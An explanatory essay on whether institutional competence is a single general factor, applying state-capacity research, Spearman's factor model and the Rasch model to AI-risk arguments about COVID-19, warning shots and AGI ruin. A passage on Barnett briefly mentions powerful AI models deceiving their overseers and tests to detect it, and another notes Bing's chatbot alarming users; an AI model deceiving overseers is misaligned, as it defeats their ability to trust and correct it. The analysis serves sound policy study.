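# Is institutional competence one general factor or many separate capacities?

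## What would it mean for institutional competence to be one thing?

Institutional competence is how well an organisation, a government or a whole society performs the tasks it sets itself or others expect of it. People usually guess how a country will cope with a new danger by looking at how it coped with the last one. That guess is sound only if competence at one kind of task tends to come with competence at others, and political scientists have argued about whether it does since at least the 1980s.

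The US response to COVID-19 in 2020 is a hard case for anyone who predicts how well a government will do one task from how well it does another. Early in the year, the federal government failed for weeks to supply laboratories with a working test for the virus. By December, it had helped pharmaceutical companies deliver vaccines in under a year through Operation Warp Speed, a funding and supply programme. Both efforts ran under the same president and mostly under the same health department. Someone who judged the government by its tests in March would have expected little from its vaccine effort.

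One view of such cases is that the tests are an exception, because competence normally carries over between domains, meaning kinds of task such as collecting taxes, testing for a virus or regulating aircraft. Dincecco and Wang rely on this view in *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* when they advise historians on how to measure past states. They write that a state's ability to raise money, its ability to gather information and the extent of its administration should be highly correlated, so a researcher who has records of only one can use it as a proxy for the whole. A plausible reason is that different tasks require many of the same abilities. Hanson and Sigman (2021) point out in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* that a state that taxes well must be able to reach its population, keep records, employ trustworthy agents and enforce compliance. A vaccination campaign needs most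 of the same things.

The rival view is that governments build each capacity separately. Theda Skocpol (1985), in *Bringing the State Back In*, quotes the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who saw no reason to assume that a state has the same strengths and weaknesses in all its policies. He wrote that a state might be able to build an efficient transport network but not to change its medical system. Vom Hau, in *State capacity and inclusive development*, makes a similar point about effective poverty programmes alongside an ineffective health service. Suryanarayan (2024) reviews newer research in *Endogenous State Capacity* and concludes that the capacities to tax, to coerce and to run a legal system do not necessarily rise and fall together.

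Many scholars, including Skocpol, think competence is partly general and partly specific to a policy area. A page before the Krasner passage, she names loyal, skilled officials and plentiful money as basic to a state's success in "all sorts of goals". A page later she calls unevenness across policy areas one of the most important facts about a state's power. The two statements are compatible, because money and good staff help everywhere and the rest depends on what a government has built in the particular field. Scholars still dispute how much of competence is general, and a forecaster needs to know. The failed tests of early 2020 should have greatly lowered everyone's hopes for the vaccines if competence carried over completely, but should have made no difference if it did not carry over at all.

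### The comparison with general intelligence

Psychologists have had much the same argument about people. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in subjects such as classics, French and mathematics with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. Pupils who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, even when the subjects seemed to have little in common. Spearman proposed that a single general ability contributes to every test, alongside an ability specific to each. A general factor, in this sense, is one unobserved variable that partly explains performance in every domain. Because it explains only part of performance, a pupil could be good at classics and poor at music without contradicting Spearman's theory.

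For governments, countries replace pupils and domains replace school subjects. The claim that institutional competence is one thing then becomes a claim about correlations between domains, which a researcher can test with scores for enough countries.

The comparison needs some care, though, because a correlation does not identify its cause. Pupils' marks might rise together because some pupils have better schooling, and governments' results might rise together because some countries are rich. The economist Bryan Caplan presses this objection in *"State Capacity" Is Sleight of Hand*, using a concept he calls "social capacity". Informed observers already know that good outcomes go together, he argues, and want to learn why. This is a serious objection to offering a general factor as an explanation. It has less force against a forecaster, who can use a correlation without understanding it, at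 least while new problems resemble the old ones in whatever way produced the correlation. For a danger with no close precedent, the forecaster also needs to know why good outcomes go together.

Spearman's pupils also sat the same tests, and presumably most of them tried. Governments often decline to sit the test at all.

### Ability, willingness, luck and difficulty

In ordinary speech, "incompetence" covers government failures with several different causes. A government may lack the staff, money or knowledge to do a task. It may have all of these but not want to do the task. It may try, act sensibly and still be unlucky, as when a promising vaccine fails in trials for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Or it may have taken on a harder task than the government its critics hold up as a model.

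Difficulty probably does not explain the American record in 2020, since most people would have called the vaccine the harder task. Luck is harder to rule out, because we cannot tell from one success and one failure how often the same officials, with the same plans, would have got the same results.

Political scientists have worked hardest to separate a state's ability to carry out its chosen policies from its willingness to choose them. They call this ability state capacity. Much of their work starts from the sociologist Michael Mann, who wrote in 1984 of a state's power to penetrate society and put political decisions into effect throughout its territory. Hanson and Sigman narrow the idea to the functions that scholars most commonly think a modern state must perform: protecting against external threats, keeping internal order, providing the basic infrastructure an economy needs, and raising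 revenue.

Hanson and Sigman deliberately keep their list of capacities short, because scoring states by their results in every policy field would confuse what a state can do with what its politicians have chosen to prioritize. They cite Francis Fukuyama's description of the United States as a state that takes on a relatively limited range of activities but is very strong within that range. Weak results in a field that a government has mostly left alone may therefore reflect its priorities, and they don't show that it would fail if it made a serious attempt.

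In theory, a state's ability to provide public goods is clearly separate from its willingness to provide them. Williams (2020), in *Beyond State Capacity*, compares the usual view to a simple economic model of a firm. Capacity determines which combinations of public goods the state could produce with its skills, knowledge and resources, and politicians choose the combination they prefer.

Williams thinks that real bureaucracies rarely work this way. An agency consists of many people with different aims and incentives, who answer to several political masters whose instructions are incomplete and keep changing. An agency can have able staff and a minister who wants a task done, and still not do it. Neither "unable" nor "unwilling" describes such an agency well. Williams recommends that researchers measure what bureaucracies have actually done, because any statement about what they could do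 is speculative. Actual performance can be observed, but it also reflects the political choices that Hanson and Sigman took care to exclude.

A choice to limit the state can also leave it unable to act later. Dincecco and Wang describe how high-caste elites in early twentieth-century India weakened the state's power to tax because they feared that lower-caste voters would demand more public goods and make them pay. Later officials who could not collect enough revenue would have lacked the capacity to do so, but because of an earlier group's deliberate choice. It is therefore easier to distinguish inability from unwillingness in a decision made this year than in a record that covers several decades.

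### Agency, country and civilisation

The claim that competence is one thing could mean that an agency that does one of its jobs well tends to do its other jobs well. It could also mean that countries that outdo their neighbours in one domain tend to outdo them in most. Some writers apply the claim to civilisation as a whole, and suggest that humanity is either generally good or generally bad at handling its problems.

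Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. Suppose the agencies in one state score between 50 and 90 for performance, with an average of 70, while those in another score between 20 and 60, with an average of 40. The first state is more capable overall, but its worst agency scores lower than the second state's best. If that worst agency alone has to handle a new danger, the national average will overstate the state's ability to respond.

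Williams also argues that the concept of state capacity becomes less useful the closer one gets to a specific organisation or policy. Scholars developed it to explain why strong bureaucracies arose in some states and not in others. He points to successful bureaucracies in poor countries with generally weak states, and to well-known failures of implementation in rich countries with supposedly capable ones. Skocpol and Kenneth Finegold had earlier found a similar contrast within the United States, describing the Department of Agriculture after the First World War as "an island of state strength in an ocean of weakness".

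We can't use correlations to test whether civilisation as a whole has a general factor of competence, because there is only one civilisation. Spearman found a general factor by comparing many pupils, and it accounted for differences between them. One pupil's report card shows which subjects went well, but not whether pupils who do well in French also tend to do well in mathematics. Similarly, a list of what humanity has done well and badly can't show whether competence in one field goes with competence in another. Anyone who claims that civilisation's competence is one thing has to argue from causes that operate in every field, or use evidence from comparing countries and hope that it also applies to civilisation.

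### Adequacy

Writers on AI risk usually call institutional competence "adequacy", meaning whether a society's institutions are good enough to solve the problem in front of them. The term comes from *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who works on AI alignment. The book's subject is broader than AI. Yudkowsky asks when a person should expect to do better than established experts, and he answers by looking at the incentives those experts face.

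His formal definition is narrow. A part of society is adequate at, say, saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if somebody has already taken all the obvious opportunities to save that many lives at that price. Each judgement of adequacy is therefore about a particular part of society and the rate at which it turns one thing into another, such as dollars into years of healthy life or research hours into effective treatments. A toy model of academic research shows how a field can fall short. Suppose researchers will take up any project that brings enough citations for the work involved, and funders will pay for any project that brings them enough prestige. A cheap project that would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige will not happen, even if everyone in the model is clever and hard-working. An altruistic researcher who wants to do it will find no funder, and an altruistic funder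 will find no qualified researcher.

By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky expects competence to vary greatly between fields. He thinks people are most competent at the short-term pricing of large companies' shares relative to one another, where thousands of well-paid specialists compete, feedback is fast, and whoever spots an error makes money by correcting it. His main example of failure is the Bank of Japan, which in his view created too little money for years and cost the country trillions of dollars. Its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could correct the mistake. He adds that investors had understood the mistake and already allowed for it in the price of Japanese shares, so in his account competence and incompetence on the same question existed in the same country at the same time.

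The example is weaker than Yudkowsky makes it. He reports that real output grew by 2.3% immediately after the bank reversed its policy under a new governor. Matthew Barnett, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, disputes that the benefits were so stark, although he does not call the new policy a mistake. A reader commenting online on the book's first chapter noted that Japanese output per working-age adult still grew by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, compared with 2.0% in the United States. The size of the bank's failure is therefore open to doubt, though the case for studying incentives does not depend on Japan.

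The Bank of Japan's failure, whatever its size, was not one of state capacity, because the bank could create money all along and did so once its leaders wished to. Yudkowsky still counts the earlier refusal as inadequacy, because his test is whether the thing gets done. A highly capable state can therefore be inadequate, so a measure of state capacity can't simply replace a measure of adequacy.

Yudkowsky mostly applies the word to particular fields rather than to a whole society. He tells readers who hope to outperform the experts to divide civilisation into "areas of lower and greater competency". In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he advises them to judge one facet of civilisation at one time and place, and warns that anyone who finds inadequacy every time they look has stopped seeing anything. He had made this sort of mistake himself. After reading attacks on string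 theory, he came to doubt that theoretical physicists could predict a new kind of particle, and he lost a $25 bet, at even odds, that nobody would find the Higgs boson.

But Yudkowsky also applies the idea of adequacy to whole societies. The first chapter contains a "civilizational inadequacy thesis", which uses "the overall competence of human civilization" to explain why blunders like the Bank of Japan's should surprise nobody. The publisher's page for the book also refers to "an adequate civilization" without naming a field. This use is consistent with the field-specific one if the thesis concerns an average. Yudkowsky thinks that well-aligned incentives are rare, so most fields will perform worse than an outsider would hope, and a few will perform superbly. That is a claim about how competent fields are overall, and it leaves open whether competence in one field predicts competence in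 another. A reader who already accepts the low average learns nothing more about one field from a failure in another, unless the same incentives are at work in both.

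## Why do some arguments about AI risk rely on a single competence variable?

Several researchers who expect advanced AI to end in disaster base part of their case on a judgement about institutions in general. Nate Soares, who in 2022 ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, states that judgement most openly. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) estimated a more than 90% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would bring ruin within our lifetimes.

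### Many conditions, one variable

Soares supports his estimate with a list of things that must go right. There must be a way of using early AGI that prevents disaster, and a leading developer must know of it, accept it and have enough time to finish the work. Governments must not blunder in ways that stop it. Other conditions concern alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Within the developer, staff must tell real solutions from fake ones under great time pressure, spot warning signs and keep the technology from leaking. Soares calls this a toy model and grants that success in one place can make up for failure in another. For example, a good enough technical solution might make worldwide coordination unnecessary.

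The probabilities of the conditions on a list like this can't simply be multiplied together, because the conditions are not independent. If there were ten independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, the chance of survival would be below 0.1%. Soares had himself warned others against making an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many steps. He agrees that the conditions are correlated, especially "through the fact that the world is derpy", by which he means that humanity bumbles. A world able to solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the rest.

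Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that humanity is highly competent and meets each condition with a probability of 95%. Otherwise it meets each with a probability of 45%. Each condition still has a 50% chance of being met, but the chance of meeting all ten is now about 6%, roughly sixty times the figure for independent conditions. Nearly all of that 6% comes from the case where humanity is highly competent. A single competence variable therefore makes the outlook less gloomy. Soares says that however many problems he adds to the list, the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

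His pessimism thus depends on how likely the competent case is, and he uses COVID-19 as evidence. He says the US federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He concludes that humanity is "pretty deep in the competence-hole". In the invented example, if the pandemic persuades someone to lower the chance of the competent case from 10% to 1%, their estimated chance of survival drops from 6% to 0.6%, even though they have learned nothing new about AI.

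Soares also says his view would change most if he learned that humanity will rapidly become much more competent about AGI "than it appears to be about everything else". So he accepts that competence about AI could differ from competence elsewhere, but he thinks this is unlikely.

Soares's argument depends on two correlations: one among the conditions on his list, and one between those conditions and the performance of health agencies in 2020. The first is likely, because the same companies, researchers and officials will deal with most of the conditions, but the second does not follow from it. Someone who thinks competence at handling AI carries over from one AI problem to another, but is separate from competence in public health, can agree with everything Soares says about correlated conditions and leave the estimate where it was before the pandemic.

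If one variable did matter this much, raising it would be the obvious remedy. Jackson Wagner, commenting on a later post by Soares, asked why people who despair of governments show so little enthusiasm for new kinds of institution, such as charter cities or decision-making by prediction market. He conceded that such reform is slow and that AI might arrive sooner.

### The pandemic as an easy test

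Almost as soon as COVID-19 spread, people used it to draw conclusions about larger dangers. In February 2020 one blogger called the outbreak partly a test run for a real existential risk (a threat to humanity's whole future), and repeated the remark that June in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*. In March, Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) treated the failure to prepare as a bad sign for a century in which such risks will grow.

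Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, wrote in the monthly newsletter *July 2020 News* (2020) that "corona was x-risk on easy mode", a phrase others have since quoted. Gwern argued that respected people had warned of a pandemic in detail for decades, and that the danger was easy to understand, had historical precedents and would have cost little to prepare for. The virus then spread slowly enough for everyone to watch for almost half a year, while travel bans, contact tracing and home-made masks could have halted it, yet most of the world failed to stop it. Gwern added that, in the worst case, AI would have none of the features that made the virus easy to deal with.

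Gwern's list is good evidence that AI is a harder problem than the virus, but weaker evidence that failure on the virus predicts failure on AI. Gwern also mentions that cheap measures did halt the virus in some places, which makes it harder to blame the failures elsewhere on something all of humanity shares.

The remark was a note on a more careful essay, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), in which Victoria Krakovna asked what the pandemic implied for a world where AI advances gradually. She used the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people think a slow takeoff would be safer, because institutions could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem.

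Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued that the pandemic offered all three advantages and that most institutions wasted them. Governments had learned from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but they did not adapt those lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the disease spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the virus as "just like the flu". She wrote that unless institutions improve before general AI arrives, it is unclear that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one.

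When a reader asked, though, she described the COVID-19 response as a minor update to her assessment of AI risk, and as mildly surprising given what she already thought of institutions. That is reasonable for someone who expected a poor performance and saw a slightly worse one. Only people who had expected governments to do well should have changed their minds much.

After the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, Krakovna reviewed her essay and stood by it. She believed governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, although Canada and the United Kingdom imposed travel bans when the variant was already spreading at home. She took the faster reaction as a hopeful sign that institutions may get better at heeding warnings with practice, at least when the warnings resemble earlier ones. If she is right, institutions become more competent in the fields where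 they practise, and the response to COVID-19 is mainly evidence of how governments handle a problem they have neglected.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought it quite likely that institutions had failed on a large scale in 2020, but he did not expect the same failure with AI. Most governments took about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, to act. That was too slow for a virus, but Shah expects decision-makers to have years to deal with gradually improving AI. He also pointed out that alignment research aims to stop dangerous systems from being built, whereas the failures of 2020 were mostly failures to limit a disease that already existed. He had also argued that the pandemic posed unfamiliar problems, but largely withdrew this argument after another reader listed failures on problems that everyone understood. Krakovna said she was not very confident in the analogy.

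### Would a warning help?

The hope Krakovna drew from practice depends on governments reacting to a first, survivable disaster. Soares's *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) argued against relying on such a disaster. Its test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists study a pathogen by altering it to spread more easily or cause worse disease. In early 2021, Soares had urged people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, to practice for AI by getting governments to act sanely on biological risk.

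Soares considers stopping dangerous pathogen research much easier than controlling AI. He writes that governments often fund the laboratories themselves and that only a few researchers want the experiments, whereas enormous commercial interests favour rapid progress in AI. The case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is also more abstract, while a pandemic had just killed millions of people. Yet by October 2022 the campaigners against the research had achieved "approximately nothing", and the US government was still funding work that he thought made matters worse. He reasons that if governments cannot stop this research after a real pandemic, they will not manage AI after a mere warning.

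The reasoning resembles inferring that someone who can't lift 20 kilograms will not lift 50. That inference works because lifting is one ability and the lifter is trying. But the US government chose to continue the research, rather than trying and failing to restrict it. Some readers also doubted that campaigners had made the "valiant effort" Soares credited them with, and asked which campaigns he meant. One reader described how $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was included in President Biden's main spending plan and then dropped. This reader thought its supporters had enough access to put the money on the agenda but not enough power to protect it from rival interests. Another, who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic, came to think that influencing government was easy and that too few people tried.

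Soares could answer that it doesn't matter why the dangerous research continues, since it continues either way. That is correct if the question is whether institutions are adequate, in Yudkowsky's sense. But the reason matters a good deal for a forecast, because politicians who ignored an obscure research grant might behave differently if they believed that AI threatened their own states or lives.

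Soares considers two replies to his argument. One is that reducing AI risk may require only modest help from governments, a view he says he doesn't really understand. The other is that advisers who understand the danger were too junior in 2021 and will be more senior when the next crisis comes. He has some sympathy with this, but wants to know why they should be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

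Gwern has a more general reason to doubt the value of warnings. A reader's comment under *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes his remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He was writing about the reaction in 2023 to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had alarmed some of its users. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone can call it a minor fault that engineers have since fixed. This could happen in any field, so the argument does not depend on a correlation between pandemics and AI.

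Events in 2023 nonetheless gave the optimists some evidence. Matthew Barnett, the critic of Yudkowsky's Bank of Japan example, argued late that year that many stories about AI risk rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He cited President Biden's executive order on AI (which President Trump revoked in January 2025), Britain's AI safety summit, congressional hearings and a public statement in which leading scientists warned of extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy, and Barnett expected regulation to tighten as AI systems grew more capable. He estimated a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models, such as testing a model in a simulation or checking its answers with a separate lie detector.

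Barnett's evidence is good against the claim that nobody will pay attention, but weaker against the claim that governments will act badly, and he doesn't claim otherwise. His own example of a blunder is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, in which Congress made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the copying itself was legal. Attention can also lead to harmful policy. Under the *Warning Shots* post, a commenter posting as LawrenceC suggested that the United States takes AI more seriously than COVID-19 because it sees a contest with China. Another reader replied that such a government might race to build the dangerous system first.

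### The law of continued failure

Soares ends his post on warning shots by referring readers to the "law of continued failure". Yudkowsky explains one version of this law in MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, Amber has invested in a company that will use drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Coral, a security expert, learns that the company's head, Mr Topaz, is not worried that thieves might trick the drones into handing over money. Amber hopes that tactful advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%.

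Coral tells her that chances of success often follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which an improvement multiplies the odds rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that multiplies his odds of success by five brings them to 200,000 to 1, and his chance still rounds to 0.0%. The same improvement would raise a project's chance from 15% to about 47%. On this reading, the law of continued failure holds that an institution that fails by a wide margin will keep failing after a moderate improvement, while one that fails narrowly may well succeed next time.

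This helps explain why Soares remained pessimistic even as governments took more interest in AI. He thinks humanity is on the flat part of the curve, where even a large improvement in competence barely changes the outcome. Barnett and Krakovna's more hopeful readers think it is on the slope.

In the same dialogue, Coral warns against judging people by their general ability. Amber protests that Topaz has made real advances in drone technology and can't be stupid. Coral replies that "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways in which a system could fail under attack, seems to be a separate talent from programming ability and from *g*, psychologists' name for Spearman's general factor. Otherwise, she says, the Internet would be far more secure than it is. When Amber finds it hard to believe that so many successful investors could lack this skill, Coral says that Amber is compressing her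 sense of people's status and her estimate of this one ability "into a single dimension", which Coral says is not a good idea.

Yudkowsky is consistent here. The curve describes one project's distance from success at one task, so Topaz can be near the top for drone hardware and at the bottom for security. Coral judges Topaz by his attitude to security, not by an unrelated failure. She extends her conclusion only to other fields in which a complex system must withstand strong pressure, because she thinks they all require the same rare skill.

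By Coral's standard, the COVID-19 response is evidence of how well institutions would handle AI risk to the extent that the two problems require the same skill. Both plausibly require acting on a warning before the harm is visible, but handling AI risk does not require distributing masks.

### Which institutions failed?

Soares writes of humanity's competence, but his pandemic examples are about the US federal government. Other governments did much better in the early months. Participants in a later online discussion named Taiwan, Vietnam, New Zealand, Australia, Iceland and Czechia. One participant estimated that a good early response was between one and two standard deviations above the median. If responses were normally distributed, roughly between one country in six and one in forty would have done that well.

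Another critic went further, arguing that civilisation cannot be the reason the United States did badly and others did not, because all these countries belong to human civilisation. A defender of the idea replied that "civilisation" can mean one particular society. This reading preserves the explanation, but American society's failure is weak evidence of how humanity will handle AI. A shared cause might still explain why the average response was poor, but not why responses differed. The differences are large enough that a forecaster should ask which governments will be making the decisions.

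With AI, however, a few good performers may not be enough. A well-run country could keep the virus out and protect its own people. But Soares argues that a single careless developer of AGI can ruin everybody, so everyone able to build it must be cautious at the same time, unless one organisation is years ahead. A reader of Krakovna's essay expected AI companies to differ as countries had, with some resembling New Zealand and Singapore and others unable to slow down, in which case the worst company would matter more than the average one.

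Some of Soares's colleagues thought he was looking at the wrong institutions. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, commented under the post that he had always hoped warning shots would change the behaviour of AI companies already sensitive to the risk, not lead to new laws. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%, but thought that if one came, there was an 80% chance that civilisation would devote more resources to alignment and become more cautious about building stronger systems. He largely agreed with Soares about governments, but expected most of the change to come from AI researchers, whom he thought easier to persuade.

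The forecaster Eli Lifland broke the question down differently and reached a much lower figure. He gave a 75% chance that a warning shot would happen, 50% that people worried about AI would have a good plan for it, 35% that they would have the influence to carry the plan out, and 5% that the plan would then make the difference between doom and a flourishing future. Multiplying these gives 0.66%. His pessimism comes mostly from how hard he thinks the problem is, and much less from institutional incompetence.

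### Failing the easier task

The most direct reply to Soares is that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even if the first is objectively harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made this reply in a comment that has circulated under the name "Daniel K.", where he explained that a government is "big and diverse and crazy". He called it the only viable counterargument he had heard, and said it gave him perhaps a 10% hope that governments would behave sanely about AGI. He added that COVID-19 is only one example and not overwhelming evidence, and that he would find the reply more convincing if people could find cases of governments doing well on problems that seemed harder than the pandemic.

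Other readers offered examples of governments and companies acting before a disaster, which Soares doubts they can do. Before the year 2000, governments and companies repaired software that would have misread the new date. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began in 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons of the former Soviet Union. Governments also fund telescopes to find asteroids that might hit the Earth. It is much less clear whether these tasks were harder than controlling a pandemic. The date problem had a fixed deadline, and an organisation that ignored it would mainly have hurt itself. Asteroid surveys are cheap. Many people also hope to make a fortune from AI, while nobody stood to make one from faulty dates or undetected asteroids.

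Nuclear weapons are a better example. A commenter, Mau, argued that slowing their spread had been much harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because states have stronger reasons to want bombs than to want risky experiments. LawrenceC agreed that it was probably harder, but credited the success to the United States and the Soviet Union, which both opposed the spread of these weapons and could coerce smaller states. Mau replied that the case was still enough to prove Kokotajlo's point. If they are right about the difficulty, this is an order reversal, in which governments succeeded at the harder task and failed at the easier one. Soares then can't infer that governments will fail at AI merely because they failed at something easier.

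He could still be right to expect failure. Kaj Sotala, another participant, recalled that the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg studied past bans and found that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". For example, chemical weapons are not very effective in modern war, and manufacturers found good substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer. LawrenceC thought AI research was far more useful and profitable than most of the military technologies that states have failed to ban. If so, banning it would be harder than any problem that international agreements have solved.

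One of Soares's defenders used this difficulty to make a different argument, which does not treat COVID-19 as proof that governments always fail. The defender argues that AI is harder than anything governments have done well, including their work on nuclear weapons, the Y2K bug and asteroids, so handling it would require some government to perform better than any has before. On this view, the pandemic was probably the best available chance to test whether campaigners could bring about such an improvement, and they did not even get governments to perform as well as on those earlier problems.

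This argument doesn't need a general factor, so it is more robust than the one in Soares's first post. It compares the difficulty of AI with the best that governments have achieved, so neither their average competence nor the correlation between fields matters. But for the same reason, the pandemic provides little evidence for or against it. The successes of 2020, such as Operation Warp Speed, are better evidence about the limits of government than the failures are. The pandemic also provides some evidence about how much campaigners can improve a government's performance, but only to the extent that they seriously tried. The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI is harder than anything governments have done well, and people who disagree about alignment will disagree about that claim whatever they think of the COVID-19 response.

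LawrenceC took a position between Soares and Kokotajlo. He wrote that governments have "a general factor of sanity", but that each government's competence also varies tremendously between tasks. Michael Townsend went further and suggested that a government's competence in a given field may be fairly arbitrary, and that the difficulty of the problem is only one of many influences on it. He would rather study what makes governments more or less competent in general, and use the answer to shape AI policy, than search history for problems that resemble AI.

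## What would the record look like if there were a single factor?

LawrenceC's view, that competence is partly general and partly specific to the task, looks at first like one that no evidence could contradict. Spearman's model of test scores makes it precise enough to check. In that model, a country's performance in any domain has two parts:

performance in a domain = (loading × general factor) + specific part

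A country's general factor has the same value in every domain, while the specific part might reflect an excellent network of laboratories or an incompetent minister. The model assumes that the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another and with the general factor.

If we scale all scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, a domain's loading is the correlation between performance in that domain and the general factor. The square of the loading is the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) that the general factor accounts for. With a loading of 0.6, general competence accounts for 36% of the variance between countries, and the specific part accounts for the other 64%. Two domains have only the general factor in common, so the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

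### How much one domain reveals about another

If every domain has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor, any two domains correlate at 0.36. If scores are normally distributed, a country above the median in one domain has a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of being above the median in another, where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For a correlation of 0.36, this is about 62%, compared with 50% if the domains were unrelated. So about 38% of the countries in the better half in one domain would be in the worse half in another, even though a general factor affects both. With loadings of 0.9, the correlation is 0.81 and the probability rises to about 80%.

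Extreme results are more informative. A country two standard deviations below average in one domain is behind about 98% of the others. With loadings of 0.6, its expected score in a second domain is 0.72 standard deviations below average, but it has a 22% chance of being above average there. With loadings of 0.9, that chance is about 0.3%.

A forecaster can better predict competence in one domain by averaging several others, because domain-specific strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. But the gain is limited. If every domain has a loading of 0.6, the average of five correlates with a sixth at about 0.52, and adding more domains can't raise the correlation above 0.6. Even a perfect measure of general competence would leave out the part specific to the sixth domain, which can't be inferred from the others.

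| Loading of every domain | Correlation between two domains | Chance that a country above the median in one is above it in the other | Correlation of a five-domain average with a sixth | Ceiling, however many domains one averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 53% | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 62% | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 72% | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 80% | 0.88 | 0.9 |

If there were a single factor, average performance across familiar domains could correlate with performance in a new domain no more strongly than the new domain's loading on that factor, and nobody knows that loading for a new kind of danger. Five familiar domains with loadings of 0.9 give an excellent measure of general competence, but their average would correlate at only about 0.29 with a new domain whose loading was 0.3. Good evidence that familiar domains correlate with each other therefore doesn't show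 how well they predict a new one.

A single factor would also produce constant ratios between correlations, because the correlation between any two capacities would be the product of their loadings on that factor. Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for collecting taxes, 0.8 for running courts, 0.6 for vaccination and 0.5 for regulating aircraft. Tax collection then correlates with vaccination at 0.54 and with aircraft regulation at 0.45, while courts correlate with them at 0.48 and 0.40. Each tax figure is 1.125 times the matching court figure, because 0.9 is 1.125 times 0.8. Spearman looked for constant ratios like these when he tested for a general factor. If tax offices and courts also shared something of their own, such as a good land registry, their correlation would exceed 0.72, the product of their loadings, and a researcher would have to add a narrower factor to explain the excess.

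### Comparing only similar countries

A correlation also depends on which countries a researcher compares. Suppose the loadings are 0.8, so that two domains correlate at 0.64 worldwide. General competence then accounts for 0.64 of the variance in each domain, and the specific part accounts for 0.36. Suppose also that the standard deviation of general competence among rich states is a third of its worldwide value. Its variance is then a ninth as large, or about 0.07. If the specific parts vary as much as before, the total variance in each domain is 0.43, and the correlation between domains is 0.07 divided by 0.43, or about 0.16. A rich state above the rich-state median in one domain would be above it in the other only 55% of the time, compared with 72% for countries worldwide.

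Competence has the same effect on performance among similar states as across a wider range of states, but similar states differ less in competence, so the specific parts of performance account for most of the variation. Statisticians call this range restriction. Similarly, height helps enormously in basketball but poorly predicts which professional player will score most, since nearly all of them are tall.

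A weak correlation among rich democracies is therefore poor evidence against a general factor. A strong worldwide correlation can help a forecaster predict whether Denmark or Haiti would run a better vaccination campaign, but it is poor evidence that the forecaster can rank rich democracies. For a choice between Denmark and the Netherlands, it is much less useful than the correlation among rich democracies.

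Researchers can also introduce this restriction without noticing. Few countries tried to develop their own COVID-19 vaccine, and most of those had money and strong scientific institutions. A researcher who compared those countries' vaccine results with their performance in other areas would already have left out most of the world's variation in competence.

### Failing the easy test

Correlations only compare countries with one another, so we can't use them to predict whether a country will succeed. A country that outperforms all the others may still fail at a task that none of them can do. Soares's inference from pathogen research to AI is about success and failure, so it requires a scale that measures the competence of governments and the difficulty of tasks in the same units.

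The sociologist Louis Guttman described the strictest scale of this kind in the 1940s. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a task also passes every easier task. Five tasks allow 32 patterns of success and failure, but only six fit the scale: failing everything, passing only the easiest task, passing only the two easiest, and so on. If governments fitted such a scale, a government that failed an easy task would always fail a harder one, and a single exception would show that they did not fit.

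Real performance involves luck, so the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch replaced certainty with probability in a model he published in 1960 for school tests:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(competence − difficulty)))

A government whose competence equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of succeeding at it. The chance follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, rising to 73% when competence is one unit higher than the difficulty and 88% when it is two units higher.

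Under the model, failing an easy task is evidence that a government will fail a harder one, with some qualifications. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to have a competence of +2 or −2. The observer should give it a 39% chance of passing a task of difficulty +1. Then the government fails an easier task, of difficulty −1. A competent government would fail that task about 5% of the time and an incompetent one about 73% of the time, so the observer should be 94% sure that this government is incompetent and lower its chance of passing the harder task to 9%.

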